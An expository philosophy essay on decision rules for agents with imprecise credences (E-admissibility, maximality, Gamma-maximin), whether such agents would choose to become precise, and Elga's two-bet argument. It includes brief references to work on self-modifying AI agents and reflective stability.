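# Whether an agent with imprecise credences would turn itself into a precise one

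## Imprecise credences and the rules for acting on them

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose when it does not know what its options will bring. The standard theory works with two kinds of number. Probabilities measure how strongly the agent believes in each way the world might be. They lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1 across those ways, and philosophers call them credences when they stand for degrees of belief. Utilities measure how much the agent values each outcome. To get an option's expected utility, multiply the utility it would have in each state of the world by the probability of that state, and add up the products. For a probability function p, and an option a with utility a(s) in state s:

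Eₚ(a) = Σ p(s) × a(s), summed over all states s

A precise agent has one probability function and picks an option with the highest expected utility under it. Pettigrew (2023), in *On choosing how to choose*, gives the example of a patient who has one of two illnesses and is 40% confident that it is Illness 1. Medicine 1 has a utility of 9 if the patient has Illness 1 and 3 if it is Illness 2, while Medicine 2 has utilities of 0 and 10. The expected utilities are 5.4 for Medicine 1 and 6 for Medicine 2, so the patient takes Medicine 2. At 50% confidence they would be 6 and 5, and the patient would take Medicine 1. The choice changes at a credence of about 0.44 in Illness 1.

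So a good deal can depend on a probability that the patient may have no way of determining. An agent with imprecise credences leaves that probability unsettled by representing its uncertainty with a credal set, a set of probability functions instead of a single one. If such an agent could choose how to make its future decisions, whether it would keep its set depends heavily on the rule it uses to turn the set into choices.

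One motive for credal sets is sparse evidence. Suppose a fair coin has landed heads in about fifty of a hundred tosses, and another coin, whose bias is unknown, has never been tossed. A precise agent will probably give heads a credence of 0.5 for both coins, for the first because of what it knows and for the second because nothing favors either side. A credal set distinguishes the two cases. It contains only 0.5 for the tested coin and, at the extreme, every value from 0 to 1 for the untested one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) reports a reply from defenders of precise credences, who say that the two credences of 0.5 differ in resilience. A few more tosses would hardly move the credence about the tested coin but would move the other a lot. This reply captures a difference in the evidence, but it doesn't explain why anyone would rather bet on the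 tested coin, since both bets have the same expected utility.

The other motive is that people's judgments often do not determine an exact credence, even after careful thought. Another example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy is the claim that the Earth's average surface temperature will have risen by more than four degrees by 2080. Perhaps 0.75 is a sensible credence, but there seems to be no reason to prefer it to 0.7497. A reasonable person may be unable to say whether that much warming is more or less likely than getting at least one head in two tosses of a fair coin, which has a probability of 0.75.

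It is tempting to read the set as a list of guesses at one true credence hidden somewhere in the agent's head. The philosopher Isaac Levi (1985), in *Imprecision and Indeterminacy in Probability Judgment*, rejected that reading. On Levi's view an agent may know its own mind perfectly well and still conclude that any definite number would be "unwarranted and arbitrary" on the evidence. Every function in the set is then one that the agent may use to work out expected utilities, and there is no further fact about which is the right one. (Levi called such credences "indeterminate" and kept "imprecise" for the hidden-number case. Most later writers use "imprecise" for both.)

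Suppose an agent's credence that it will rain tomorrow runs from 0.3 to 0.7, with a member of its credal set for every value in that range. A ticket on rain pays 1 unit of utility if it rains and nothing otherwise, so its expected utility is the probability of rain, p. A ticket against rain pays 1 if it stays dry and nothing otherwise, so its expected utility is 1 − p. Both expected utilities range from 0.3 to 0.7, but one rises as the other falls, so a member of the set that gives one ticket 0.3 gives the other 0.7. Listing only the two ranges would omit this relationship, which much of what follows depends on.

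### Three rules

Write P for the credal set and A for the options on offer. E-admissibility (the E stands for "expectation") permits an option only if it maximizes expected utility for at least one member of the credal set. In symbols, a is E-admissible when

(∃p ∈ P)(∀b ∈ A) Eₚ(a) ≥ Eₚ(b)

Maximality forbids an option only if some single alternative has higher expected utility for every member of the credal set. So a is maximal when

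(∀b ∈ A)(∃p ∈ P) Eₚ(a) ≥ Eₚ(b)

Bradley points out in *How to Choose Among Choice Functions* that the two formulas differ only in the order of "there is a p" and "for every b". E-admissibility requires a single probability function that ranks option a at least as high as every rival, while maximality allows a different function for each rival.

Gamma-maximin looks at the worst case. It selects the option whose lowest expected utility over the credal set is highest:

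(∀b ∈ A) min Eₚ(a) ≥ min Eₚ(b), each minimum taken over p ∈ P

Levi proposed E-admissibility in the 1970s. The term "maximal" comes from the economist Amartya Sen's work on social choice, and the statistician Peter Walley made maximality a leading rule for sets of probabilities. Gamma-maximin descends from the statistician Abraham Wald's maximin rule, which ignores probabilities and picks the option with the best worst outcome. The economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler gave Gamma-maximin its standard foundation in 1989. The two rules agree under complete ignorance, when the set contains every probability function, because the lowest expected utility is then the worst outcome, as Troffaes (2007) notes in *Decision making under uncertainty using imprecise probabilities*. When the set has only one member, E-admissibility, maximality and Gamma-maximin all reduce to maximizing expected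 utility.

### One choice that separates them

In *Extensions of Expected Utility Theory and Some Limitations of Pairwise Comparisons*, Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues describe a three-way choice in which the rules give different results. With slightly different numbers, the example applies to the rain agent, who can choose a free ticket on rain, a free ticket against rain, or 0.4 for sure.

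| Option | Expected utility | Lowest value over the set | E-admissibility | Maximality | Gamma-maximin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ticket on rain | p | 0.3 | permits | permits | rejects |
| Ticket against rain | 1 − p | 0.3 | permits | permits | rejects |
| Sure 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | forbids | permits | selects |

The sure 0.4 is not E-admissible, because p and 1 − p add up to 1, so one of the tickets has an expected utility of at least 0.5 whatever p is. It is still maximal, because maximality compares it with each ticket separately, and neither ticket has a higher expected utility at every p in the set. The ticket on rain has an expected utility of only 0.3 when p = 0.3, as does the ticket against rain when p = 0.7. Gamma-maximin selects the sure 0.4, because its minimum expected utility is 0.4 and each ticket's is 0.3.

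Suppose the agent can also toss a fair coin to decide between the tickets. The toss is worth 0.5 under every member of the set, because half of p plus half of 1 − p is 0.5 whatever the chance of rain. Gamma-maximin now selects the toss. Maximality now forbids the sure 0.4, because the toss is worth more under every member of the set. The toss is also E-admissible, because at p = 0.5 it ties with both tickets for the highest expected value. This is an instance of a theorem of Walley's, restated by Schervish and colleagues, that E-admissibility and maximality permit exactly the same options if the agent can randomize over its options in any proportions and the credal set is convex and includes its boundary.

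How much the difference between those two rules matters therefore depends partly on how often agents can randomize. Walley thought it reasonable to assume that they can. Levi (1999), in *Imprecise and Indeterminate Probabilities*, replied that agents can randomize only in exceptional situations, and that if every mixture were always available, nobody could ever face a choice between just two things. An agent can easily toss a coin to choose between two tickets, but Levi disputes the assumption that agents can randomize in general.

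If the agent cannot randomize, there are arguments for and against permitting the sure 0.4. Levi objects that maximality discards information. If the sure amount rises from 0.4 to 0.6, it becomes the best option for any p between 0.4 and 0.6. This change seems relevant, and under E-admissibility it makes the sure amount permissible, whereas maximality permits all three options both before and after. Bradley objects to E-admissibility because it permits the sure 0.4 when the only alternative is the ticket on rain, and also when the only alternative is the ticket against rain, but forbids it when both tickets are available. Levi knew about this feature and thought it made sense for an agent without determinate probabilities. The disagreement is over whether comparing options two at a time gives the agent all the information it needs. The rain example gives some reason to doubt that it does,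 because at least one of the tickets is worth at least 0.5 whatever the probability of rain, and comparing the sure 0.4 with each ticket separately misses this.

Still, every E-admissible option is maximal, and so is every option that Gamma-maximin selects. Troffaes gives an example with six options and a coin whose probability of heads lies between 0.28 and 0.70. Maximality permits four of the options, and E-admissibility permits three of those four. Gamma-maximin selects only the remaining one of the four, which pays 2.35 however the coin lands.

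### Tickets at a price

Suppose instead that the agent gets a single offer to buy a ticket on rain for 0.4. Refusing is worth 0. Buying has an expected utility of p − 0.4, which runs from −0.1 to 0.3 over the credal set. An agent that follows Gamma-maximin compares the minimum, −0.1, with 0 and refuses. If the single offer is a ticket against rain at the same price, buying has an expected utility of 0.6 − p, which has the same range, so the agent also refuses. It will pay no more than 0.3 for either ticket.

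E-admissibility and maximality always agree when there are only two options. Here they permit the agent to buy the ticket on rain, since buying is better if p = 0.7, or to refuse it, since refusing is better if p = 0.3. The same goes for the ticket against rain, with the two values swapped.

No precise agent would turn down both offers. The two expected gains, p − 0.4 and 0.6 − p, add up to 0.2 for any p, so at least one of them is positive. Advocates of credal sets regard the freedom to refuse both as an advantage. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that suspending judgment, if it means anything in practice, should include being unwilling to take either side of a bet, and a precise agent always finds at least one side acceptable. But an agent who refuses both bets when they are offered in sequence misses a sure gain of 0.2, because the two tickets together cost 0.8 and are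 certain to pay 1.

### What "permitted" means

At a price of 0.4, then, E-admissibility and maximality permit both buying and refusing, but the two options are not equally good. If they were, the agent would have to buy at any lower price. Suppose the price of the ticket on rain falls to 0.39. Buying is now slightly better than it was, whatever the weather, and its expected utility runs from −0.09 to 0.31. But refusing is still better for the member with p = 0.3, so both rules still permit it. The price has to drop below 0.3 before refusing becomes impermissible. By contrast, a precise agent with a credence of exactly 0.4 is indifferent at a price of 0.4, and the smallest discount makes it buy.

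Philosophers call such options incomparable, meaning that neither is better and they aren't equally good. The usual test is insensitivity to small improvements. This test also answers an old objection from behaviorists, who said that no behavior could distinguish incomparability from indifference, since an agent must choose something in the end. A small discount on one option will decide the choice for an indifferent agent, but it may not for an agent who finds the options incomparable.

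Calling an option permitted also doesn't mean that it is best. Bradley compares a rule of this sort to a vegetarian reading a menu, who strikes out every dish with meat in it. The remaining dishes needn't be equally good, and the vegetarian hasn't recommended any of them. *Choosing How to Choose* (Pettigrew, Campbell-Moore and Konek 2025) likewise describes incomparable options as ones that the agent does not reject and is not indifferent between. Jon Williamson, who defends precise credences, has objected that this leads to paralysis. The usual reply is that credal sets are meant to represent a lack of preference. That seems right but incomplete, because the agent still has to act when the offer arrives, and the rule doesn't determine which permitted option it should choose.

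Gamma-maximin has no such gap. Nakharutai, Destercke and Troffaes (2024) make the same distinction between rules that return one option and rules that may return several incomparable ones. Since Gamma-maximin gives every option a single score, its ties are real ties. At a price of exactly 0.3, buying the ticket on rain and refusing it both score 0, and any discount makes buying better. The drawback is that its rankings violate Independence, which requires an agent that prefers one option to another to keep that preference when a coin toss may replace either of them with the same third option. Gamma-maximin prefers the sure 0.4 to the ticket on rain, which scores 0.3. Suppose a fair coin replaces whichever the agent picks with a ticket against rain if it lands tails. The sure 0.4 becomes a gamble with a lowest expected utility of 0.35, while the ticket on rain becomes an even mix of both tickets,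 worth 0.5 throughout. The preference reverses because the two tickets hedge each other and a worst-case rule favors hedging. E-admissibility respects Independence, as Schervish and colleagues show.

Levi filled the gap by letting the agent apply a second test to the E-admissible options. The agent might, for instance, take the one with the highest minimum expected utility. The rain agent would then refuse each ticket at 0.4, as Gamma-maximin requires, but would take one of the free tickets in the three-way choice, where the sure 0.4 is not E-admissible. Bradley objects that the combined rule behaves oddly when the menu changes. In a choice between the ticket on rain and the sure 0.4, the agent must take the sure 0.4. If a ticket against rain is added, the ticket on rain becomes permissible and the sure 0.4 does not remain so.

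An agent that uses only E-admissibility can decide each case separately. It may refuse the ticket on rain at 0.4, which makes sense only for members of the set with p at or below 0.4, and later refuse the ticket against rain at the same price, which makes sense only for members with p at or above 0.6. No single member supports both refusals. Levi accepted this, writing that an agent who considers two problems in separate contexts has "not the slightest obligation" to choose by the same probability function in both.

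## What it means to choose one's own way of deciding

Levi's permission to use a different probability function in each context looks harder to defend if the agent can settle its choices in advance. Suppose the rain agent knows that a fair coin will determine whether it is offered a ticket on rain or a ticket against rain tomorrow, each at 0.4. If it waits, E-admissibility allows it to refuse whichever ticket comes. But it could also decide tonight how it will respond, and one way to do that is to become precise. Becoming precise could mean three different things.

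The agent could change its beliefs by shrinking its credal set to a single prior, which gives rain a probability of 0.5. For any two options it used to find incomparable, it would then judge one better than the other or both exactly equal. Levi would object that nothing in the evidence supports 0.5 over 0.45.

Alternatively, the agent could keep the whole range from 0.3 to 0.7 as its opinion and calculate with 0.5 when it has to choose. The prior is then a decision procedure that the agent uses while still doubting it. People often do something similar. Sunstein (2023), in *Second-Order Decisions*, describes how people and institutions adopt rules and presumptions because weighing costs and benefits case by case takes work and they know they may get it wrong. The imprecise agent's motive would be different, since it might want the procedure even if calculation took no effort and it never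 made mistakes. Pettigrew and colleagues argue that acting as if one had a precise credence doesn't amount to having one; such an agent still finds some options incomparable.

The agent could instead bind itself to a policy, a complete plan for every decision problem it may meet. One policy is to buy whichever ticket it is offered. Every prior that puts the probability of rain between 0.4 and 0.6 recommends this policy, so the agent can adopt it without choosing among those priors. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz describes binding as turning one's future self into an automaton that carries out the plan without making any decisions.

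In each case the agent buys tomorrow's ticket, but the three changes affect its other choices differently. Suppose someone unexpectedly offers a ticket on rain at 0.45. If the agent bound itself to a plan that covers only the two expected offers, it has no instruction for this one. If it adopted 0.5 as a procedure or changed its beliefs, it buys. An agent that adopted the procedure can later drop it and go back to its wider set of credences, which an agent that changed its beliefs no longer has.

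### Policies as options

Pettigrew and colleagues treat the choice of a policy as a decision problem like any other. An ordinary option has a utility in each state of the world. A policy has a utility for each pair of a state and a decision problem, namely the utility in that state of the option the policy picks from that problem. To compare policies, the agent also needs probabilities for the problems it may face. In the rain example, each offer has a probability of one half whatever the weather, and there are only four policies. Buying whichever ticket is offered is worth ½(p − 0.4) + ½(0.6 − p), which is 0.1 for any p.

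| Policy | Expected utility | At p = 0.3 | At p = 0.5 | At p = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buy whichever ticket comes | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Buy only a ticket on rain | (p − 0.4)/2 | −0.05 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| Buy only a ticket against rain | (0.6 − p)/2 | 0.15 | 0.05 | −0.05 |
| Refuse whichever ticket comes | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The agent will receive only one offer, so it isn't adding up bets over time. Even so, refusing whichever ticket comes is 0.1 worse than buying whichever comes, at every value of p.

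The options are policies rather than decision rules because a rule that permits several options has no definite utility. One could give a rule the utility of the best option it permits, but as Pettigrew and colleagues point out, a rule that permits everything would then get the top score.

Becoming precise is permitted if the agent's rule does not forbid it, favored if the rule ranks it above some particular alternative, such as carrying on as before, and required if the rule forbids everything else. Under E-admissibility, buying whichever ticket comes is favored over refusing whichever comes, because it has the higher value under every member of the credal set. It isn't required, because buying only a ticket on rain is the best policy at p = 0.7. The agent does have to take one of the first three policies, each of which is best under some member of its set, but this is a weaker demand than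 having to adopt a particular prior.

A decision rule is self-undermining if, when used to choose a policy, it forbids policies that follow the rule. It is strongly self-undermining if it forbids all of them and weakly so if it forbids only some. If it permits all of them, it is strongly self-recommending. Pettigrew (2025), in *Choosing from a point of view*, explains the terms through delegation. If your rule is strongly self-undermining, you wouldn't be happy for anyone who uses it to choose for you, whereas if it is only weakly self-undermining, you would accept some of its users and object to others. In the rain example, E-admissibility and maximality are weakly self-undermining because they permit each refusal but forbid the policy of refusing whichever ticket comes. Gamma-maximin is strongly self-undermining because it tells you to refuse each ticket on arrival but to choose the policy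 of buying.

An agent is reflectively stable if, given the choice, it has no reason by its own standards to replace its way of deciding. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) uses a similar idea for AI systems that can modify themselves, in which an agent trusts its later self if it would not prefer to modify it, given the opportunity. *Reflective stability*, by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, uses the term more strictly, for agents that would build only successors that think as they do in the relevant respect. A satisficer, which accepts any option whose expected utility reaches some threshold, meets the first definition but not Yudkowsky's. It has no reason to replace itself, but it may replace itself with a maximizer, since that would also reach the threshold. An imprecise agent whose rule permits becoming precise but does not require it is in much the same position.

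### Why expected utility maximization endorses itself

Take a precise agent with probability function p, and let m(D) be the probability it gives to facing decision problem D. Suppose that which problem arrives has no bearing on how the world is. Write π(D) for the option that a policy π picks from D. The expected utility of the policy is then

E(π) = Σ m(D) × Eₚ(π(D)), summed over all problems D

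A policy can pick only from the options in D, so Eₚ(π(D)) is at most the expected utility of the best option in D. A policy that maximizes expected utility under p reaches that value in every problem, so each term in its sum, and therefore its total, is at least as large as any other policy's. If another policy picks a worse option in a problem with positive probability, that policy's total is strictly lower. Ties make no difference, because tied options contribute the same amount.

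So maximizing expected utility is strongly self-recommending. In the table, an agent with p = 0.3 would refuse a ticket on rain and buy a ticket against it, and the policy of doing that has the highest value in the agent's column. Pettigrew and colleagues extend the result to cases where an offer is evidence about the world, perhaps because the seller has seen a forecast. The agent must then update its credences on the offer before choosing, and the same reasoning applies.

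The result depends on the agent judging its later choices by its present probabilities and utilities. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016) finds a similar condition for agents that can rewrite their own goals. An agent will not modify itself if it foresees the effects of doing so and judges the future by its current utility function. An agent that judges each future moment by the utility function it will have then has an incentive to modify itself, and one that doesn't know it can modify itself may do so by accident.

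Self-endorsement does not determine which prior an agent should have. Agents with p = 0.3 and p = 0.7 each endorse policies that fit their own credence. In Pettigrew's example, someone maximizes expected utility with a credence of one third that a tennis player will win, and doesn't know what price she will face for a bet on that player. She is happy to delegate only to people who maximize expected utility with the same credence. Similarly, Arbital's *Reflectively consistent degree of freedom* points out that more than one decision theory can endorse itself, so nobody can rely on an AI system with a bad decision theory to correct it.

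### When the choice of policy changes the problem

The proof also assumes that choosing a policy affects neither the world nor the problems the agent will face. This assumption fails in Newcomb's problem, where an agent can take either a closed box alone or both the closed box and an open box containing $1,000. A very reliable predictor puts $1 million in the closed box if it expects the agent to take only that box, and leaves it empty if it expects the agent to take both. The contents are fixed by the time the agent chooses, so causal decision theory, which assesses acts by what they cause, recommends taking both boxes. But if the agent can choose its policy before the prediction, the same theory recommends a policy of taking only the closed box. Schwarz calls it uncontroversial that an agent who can bind itself at that point should do so.

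Taking both boxes yields $1,000 more whether the closed box is full or empty. But a policy of taking both makes it very likely that the box is empty. The sums for the two policies therefore give the two cases different weights, so a policy that does better in each case may not have the larger total.

*Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015) describes another case, in which someone copies the agent and has the two copies play a Prisoner's Dilemma, a game where each player does better by defecting but both do better if both cooperate. Before the copying, causal decision theory recommends that the agent modify itself to cooperate, since both copies will inherit the change. After the copying, each copy can change only itself, and the theory aims at a different outcome.

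Demski and colleagues think that any theorem about agents that leave themselves unmodified needs a fairness assumption, because an environment could punish agents for not modifying themselves. That seems right, and it limits what one can conclude from self-undermining. If every rule that recommended replacing itself in some circumstances were wrong, Newcomb's problem alone would count against causal decision theory, and a sufficiently hostile environment could count against any rule. Pettigrew and colleagues restrict their criticism to cases where the choice of policy neither affects nor gives evidence about which problems the agent will face later or how valuable the options in them will be. The rain example is one of these cases, because the coin determines the offer whatever the agent has planned.

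### Can a self-undermining rule be correct?

In such cases Pettigrew thinks that a self-undermining rule cannot be correct. For strong self-undermining the argument goes:

1. Suppose the rule is correct, so that it forbids exactly the options that it is irrational to choose.
2. The rule forbids every policy that follows it.
3. So it is irrational to follow the rule.
4. But it cannot be irrational for an ideal agent to follow the correct rule.

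The third and fourth steps contradict each other, so the supposition was false. The fourth step needs the word "ideal" because a correct rule might be too complicated for a human to use, or take too many resources, and then it could be sensible to use something else. But a self-undermining rule forbids its own use even if using it takes no resources and always goes as intended.

If the rule is only weakly self-undermining, the second step fails. Weak self-undermining implies only that some ways of following the rule are irrational, which a defender of the rule can accept. The rule for single choices may just be incomplete, and the agent must also coordinate its choices across problems.

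David Lewis gave an earlier version of the argument in *Immodest Inductive Methods* (1971). He noted that you need a method for forming degrees of belief from evidence even to estimate how accurate such methods are. Suppose you trust one method but, using it, you estimate that a rival is more accurate. Lewis compares this to a consumer magazine that recommends a competing magazine and rates itself unacceptable. If you really trusted the method, you would switch to the rival, so your trust couldn't last.

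Lewis also made clear that passing the test proves little. A crystal-gazer may consult her crystal ball about whether crystal-gazing is reliable, and see that it is. Even a bad method can pass. Lewis proved that exactly one method in a family due to the philosopher Rudolf Carnap passes the test on any given evidence. After a single observation, that method makes one certain that the next thing will be of the same kind. Lewis kept the test and proposed rethinking the assumptions behind the result, such as the measure of accuracy. So whether a method passes depends on which rivals one considers and how one scores them. For policies, the scores depend on how likely the agent thinks each problem is.

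Pettigrew and colleagues give an example with a risk-averse rule and no credal set. An agent may be offered a choice between two investments in a company that has a 1 in 11 chance of going bust. The safe investment pays £1 million either way. The risky one pays £5 million if the company survives and nothing if it doesn't. Suppose the agent's rule would choose the risky investment, but the agent has only an 11% chance of getting the offer and will otherwise receive £1 million. A policy of investing safely guarantees £1 million. A policy of taking the risk gives a 10% chance of £5 million, an 89% chance of £1 million and a 1% chance of nothing. Many people prefer the guarantee, as the economist Maurice Allais observed. If the agent's rule also ranks the guarantee higher, it forbids the policy of taking the risk, which is the only policy that matches what the rule would choose once the offer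 came. If the rule would instead choose the safe investment, the same problem arises when the agent receives nothing without the offer. The policies then give an 11% chance of £1 million or a 10% chance of £5 million, and the people Allais had in mind prefer the second.

A defender might reply that the rule applies only to choices among acts, not policies. But the choice between these two policies has the same probabilities and payoffs as an ordinary choice between two lotteries, so the defender would have to explain why the rule covers one and not the other. *How to disagree about how to disagree* (Elga 2007) offers a loose precedent, because it defends a view that exempts itself. On that view, people should give ground to advisors who disagree with them about many things, but not about disagreement itself. Elga argues that such exemptions need not be arbitrary, since a magazine that recommends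 toasters cannot consistently say that contrary recommendations are better, and so has to rank itself first. This argument is of limited help to the defender. It explains why a consistent rule must endorse itself, but the risk-averse rule does not endorse itself when the agent works out the payoffs, and exempting the rule from the calculation does not change those payoffs.

Another reply appeals to Ulysses, who was not irrational to have himself tied to the mast before his ship passed the Sirens. But Ulysses expected the song to change his desires or cloud his judgment, whereas the investor wants to keep itself from following its own rule even though it expects no such change. If the offer comes, it will have the same utilities and the same opinion of the company, and will apply the same rule without error.

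The investor's probabilities are contrived. An agent that is certain which problem it will face has no such conflict, and Pettigrew and colleagues accept that no rule undermines itself under every distribution of problems. But they also tested one family of risk-sensitive rules on less artificial distributions, where the agent chose between two acts with randomly distributed utilities. In every case they tried, the rule ranked some other policy above those that followed the rule. This makes it harder to dismiss the conflict as a result of contrived probabilities, though they have no general theorem for these rules.

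The remaining reply is that the agent's credences might change when it learns which problem it faces. The argument assumes that they don't, because the offer is no evidence about the company and a Bayesian agent updates only on evidence. Pettigrew and colleagues grant that a defender could reject this assumption, since several of the usual arguments for Bayesian updating assume that rational agents maximize expected utility, which the defender already denies. If the agent updated in a suitable way, then when the offer arrived, the rule would recommend the policy that had looked best beforehand. But they regard this way of updating as a considerable drawback. In the example, to follow through on a policy of investing safely, the agent would have to become more worried that the company will fail simply because it got the chance to invest.

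## Losing money over a sequence of bets

An imprecise agent can also miss a certain gain when it knows exactly which bets are coming. The best-known argument against imprecise credences, which Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, put forward, uses such a case. Someone offers the agent two bets on a proposition H, one straight after the other:

- Bet A loses $10 if H is true and wins $15 otherwise.
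- Bet B wins $15 if H is true and loses $10 otherwise.

The agent cares only about money and values every dollar equally. It knows from the start that both offers are coming and that its opinion about H will not change between them. If it takes both bets, it wins one and loses the other, for a certain gain of $5. If it refuses both, it gets nothing. (If H is rain, these are the two tickets at 0.4 again, with stakes 25 times as large and both offers certain to arrive.)

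If the probability of H is p, the expected gain from A is −10p + 15(1 − p), or 15 − 25p. The expected gain from B is 15p − 10(1 − p), or 25p − 10. Elga's agent has credences in H from 0.1 to 0.8, so the expected gain ranges from −5 to 12.5 for A and from −7.5 to 10 for B. Refusing a bet has an expected gain of 0, which lies inside both ranges. So, as with the tickets, E-admissibility and maximality permit the agent to refuse either bet on its own, and Gamma-maximin requires the agent to refuse.

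A precise agent always takes at least one of the two bets, because A is worth taking if p is below 0.6, B is worth taking if p is above 0.4, and every value of p meets at least one of these conditions. Elga's main premise is that any perfectly rational agent in this situation takes at least one bet, and Elga concludes that perfectly rational agents have precise credences. Elga doesn't claim that the evidence always singles out one prior, only that a rational agent has one.

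Bradley (2018), in *A Counterexample to Three Imprecise Decision Theories*, points out that the economist Peter Hammond had used a similar problem against E-admissibility in 1988. The debate continues, and a 2026 forum post with the same title as Elga's paper, *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, endorses the conclusion.

### Elga's three classes of rules

To reach that conclusion, Elga has to show that no acceptable rule for acting on a credal set prevents the agent from refusing both bets. He sorts the candidates into permissive, strict and global rules.

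Permissive rules make each bet optional, so the agent may refuse A and then refuse B. Elga admits he has no further argument that this is irrational. He instead asks readers to picture an agent who refuses both bets with full knowledge of the setup.

Strict rules turn the credal set into exact betting prices. Under the midpoint rule, an agent whose credences run from 0.1 to 0.8 bets as if the probability were 0.45, so it takes both bets. It must also set a value of exactly $45 on a ticket that pays $100 if H is true. Elga objects that evidence too thin to settle a credence can hardly settle a price to the penny. Sud (2013), in *A forward looking decision rule for imprecise credences*, quotes a related worry from the philosopher Cian Dorr. If acting on a credal set consists only of following a strict rule, it is hard to explain how an agent who uses one member of its set as a guide differs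 from an agent who has that member as its credence.

Another defect of the midpoint rule is that an agent following it may not bet like any precise agent. Elga (2012), in *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp*, credits this point to the philosopher Sarah Moss. Suppose an agent knows that one of three horses will win but has no idea which, so its credence in each runs from 0 to 1. It values a $1 ticket on each horse at 50 cents, so it would pay up to $1.50 for three tickets that together are certain to return $1.

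Global rules connect the agent's choices to each other. Elga considers three proposals of this kind:

- *Narrowing.* Acting on a bet shrinks the credal set. An agent that refuses A drops every member that favored taking it, which leaves credences from 0.6 to 0.8, and B then looks good under all of them.
- *Planning.* An agent that refuses A also forms a plan to take B, and carries it out without changing its opinion of H.
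- *Sequences.* Each refusal is permissible by itself, but the pair of refusals is irrational.

Elga argues against narrowing with the example of someone who could reasonably wear either a rain poncho or a suede jacket. If narrowing were right, putting on the poncho would make the person confident of rain and putting on the jacket would make them confident that it will stay dry, even though neither choice is evidence about the weather.

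Against the other two proposals, Elga imagines Sally, who cares only about money and has very imprecise credences about rain. In one situation, Sally has refused A and is then offered B. In the other, B is the only bet on offer. Taking B has the same consequences in both situations, and so does refusing it. Elga concludes that refusing B cannot be irrational in one situation and rational in the other. A dislike of breaking plans would give Sally a reason to take B, but she cares only about money. A bare rule against breaking plans seems to Elga as arbitrary as a rule against breaking mirrors, though defenders of resolute choice disagree.

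### Looking ahead from the first bet

Elga originally thought that Gamma-maximin could also lead an agent to refuse both bets. His main correction in the errata was to withdraw this claim, following objections from Teddy Seidenfeld, Nils-Eric Sahlin and Paul Weirich. He had mistakenly applied the rule to each bet separately, even though the agent knows that both are coming.

In *Imprecise Probabilities and Unstable Betting Behaviour*, Mahtani (2016) works through the reasoning with Elga's numbers. If the agent has taken A, adding B guarantees $5, while keeping A alone has a lowest expected gain of −$5, so it will take B. If it has refused A, taking B has a lowest expected gain of −$7.50 and refusing B gives $0, so it will refuse B. An agent that foresees this at the first bet is in effect choosing between $5 and $0, so it takes A. This is sophisticated choice, and it lets an agent that follows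 Gamma-maximin get the $5 without changing its credences or its decision rule.

Chandler, in *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp*, proves that the result holds for any range of credences. If the lowest credence in H is above 0.4, an agent that refuses A will then take B. Otherwise the rule requires it to take A. The proof assumes that the agent knows its own credal set, and is certain that it will remember its first choice, keep its opinion of H and choose rationally at the second bet. Elga accepts that Gamma-maximin escapes the argument, but notes that it has other drawbacks, such as sometimes requiring an agent to pay to avoid relevant information.

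Chandler also proves that foresight does not help in the same way under E-admissibility or maximality. Both rules leave the agent free to take or refuse B whatever it does about A, so it can't work out which it will do. Suppose it thinks it is as likely to take B after taking A as after refusing A. B then adds the same amount to the expected value of both options, and under the member with p = 0.8, refusing A is still better by 5. So the agent may refuse A and then refuse B.

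Sud proposes an addition to E-admissibility that closes this gap. A sequence of choices is admissible if it maximizes expected utility under some member of the credal set. Taking A leads to an admissible sequence whatever the agent does next, because taking both bets is best for p between 0.4 and 0.6 and taking A alone is best for p below 0.4. Refusing A might lead to refusing both, which is best under no member. Sud's rule therefore requires the agent to take A. The rule depends only on present and future choices, so it has the same result in both of Sally's situations. When there is only one bet, it reduces to E-admissibility.

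Bradley notes that the rule does not solve Hammond's version of the problem, where every first move might lead to an inadmissible sequence. Sud discusses a variant in which the agent's twin will decide about B but the agent receives the money. The rule then permits the agent to refuse A, although the payoffs are the same as before. Sud replies that it can matter who makes the later choice, and adds that refusing A seems less clearly irrational in the twin case.

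Mahtani doubts that agents with imprecise credences can predict their own choices well enough for the Gamma-maximin solution to work. Suppose someone asks you to guess whether a jar holds at least 150 sweets. You could easily give either answer, and even a person who knew all your evidence would struggle to predict which. Mahtani thinks betting with imprecise credences is typically like this, with people deciding on a whim at any price inside the range. An agent who can't predict their second choice can't reason backward from it. If Mahtani is right, a satisfactory rule has to allow for unstable betting in general and still explain why people do not refuse both of Elga's bets. Mahtani argues that only the planning and sequence proposals have the right form for this.

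Precise credences don't easily explain why refusing both bets is a mistake either. If having them guarantees stable betting, then the unstable betting that Mahtani sees everywhere is irrational, and nearly everyone is irrational in an ordinary sense. If it doesn't, then precise credences don't explain the mistake. Mahtani's objection seems strong for people, but an agent that reliably applied Gamma-maximin to a known credal set could predict its second choice. An agent that can't predict its second choice has even more reason to settle both choices in advance.

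### Whether refusing both bets is irrational

Other replies question Elga's standard. Chandler objects that Elga never proved that precise agents meet it, since the value of taking A could depend on what the agent expects to do about B. Chandler's appendix supplies a proof, so this is only a gap in the presentation. A precise agent refuses B only if p is at most 0.4. It had the same credence when it was offered A a moment earlier, and A then added at least 5 to its expected gain, so it can't have refused both bets.

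Bradley and Steele (2014), in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, object that Elga relies on principles of rationality that are too strong. One is that an agent should never make a sequence of choices when another available sequence would certainly have been better. They reply that an agent has to make the best choice it can at the time, and that a test it can apply only in retrospect does not help it. This reply is less convincing because Elga's agent knows about both bets before it answers the first, so the missed gain does not come as a surprise.

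They also dispute the principle that an earlier choice about A should make no difference to a later choice about B. They have a point about agents that have taken A. B removes a risk for such an agent but creates one for an agent with no other bet, and Gamma-maximin is sensitive to this difference. But Sally has refused A, so she has no risk for B to remove.

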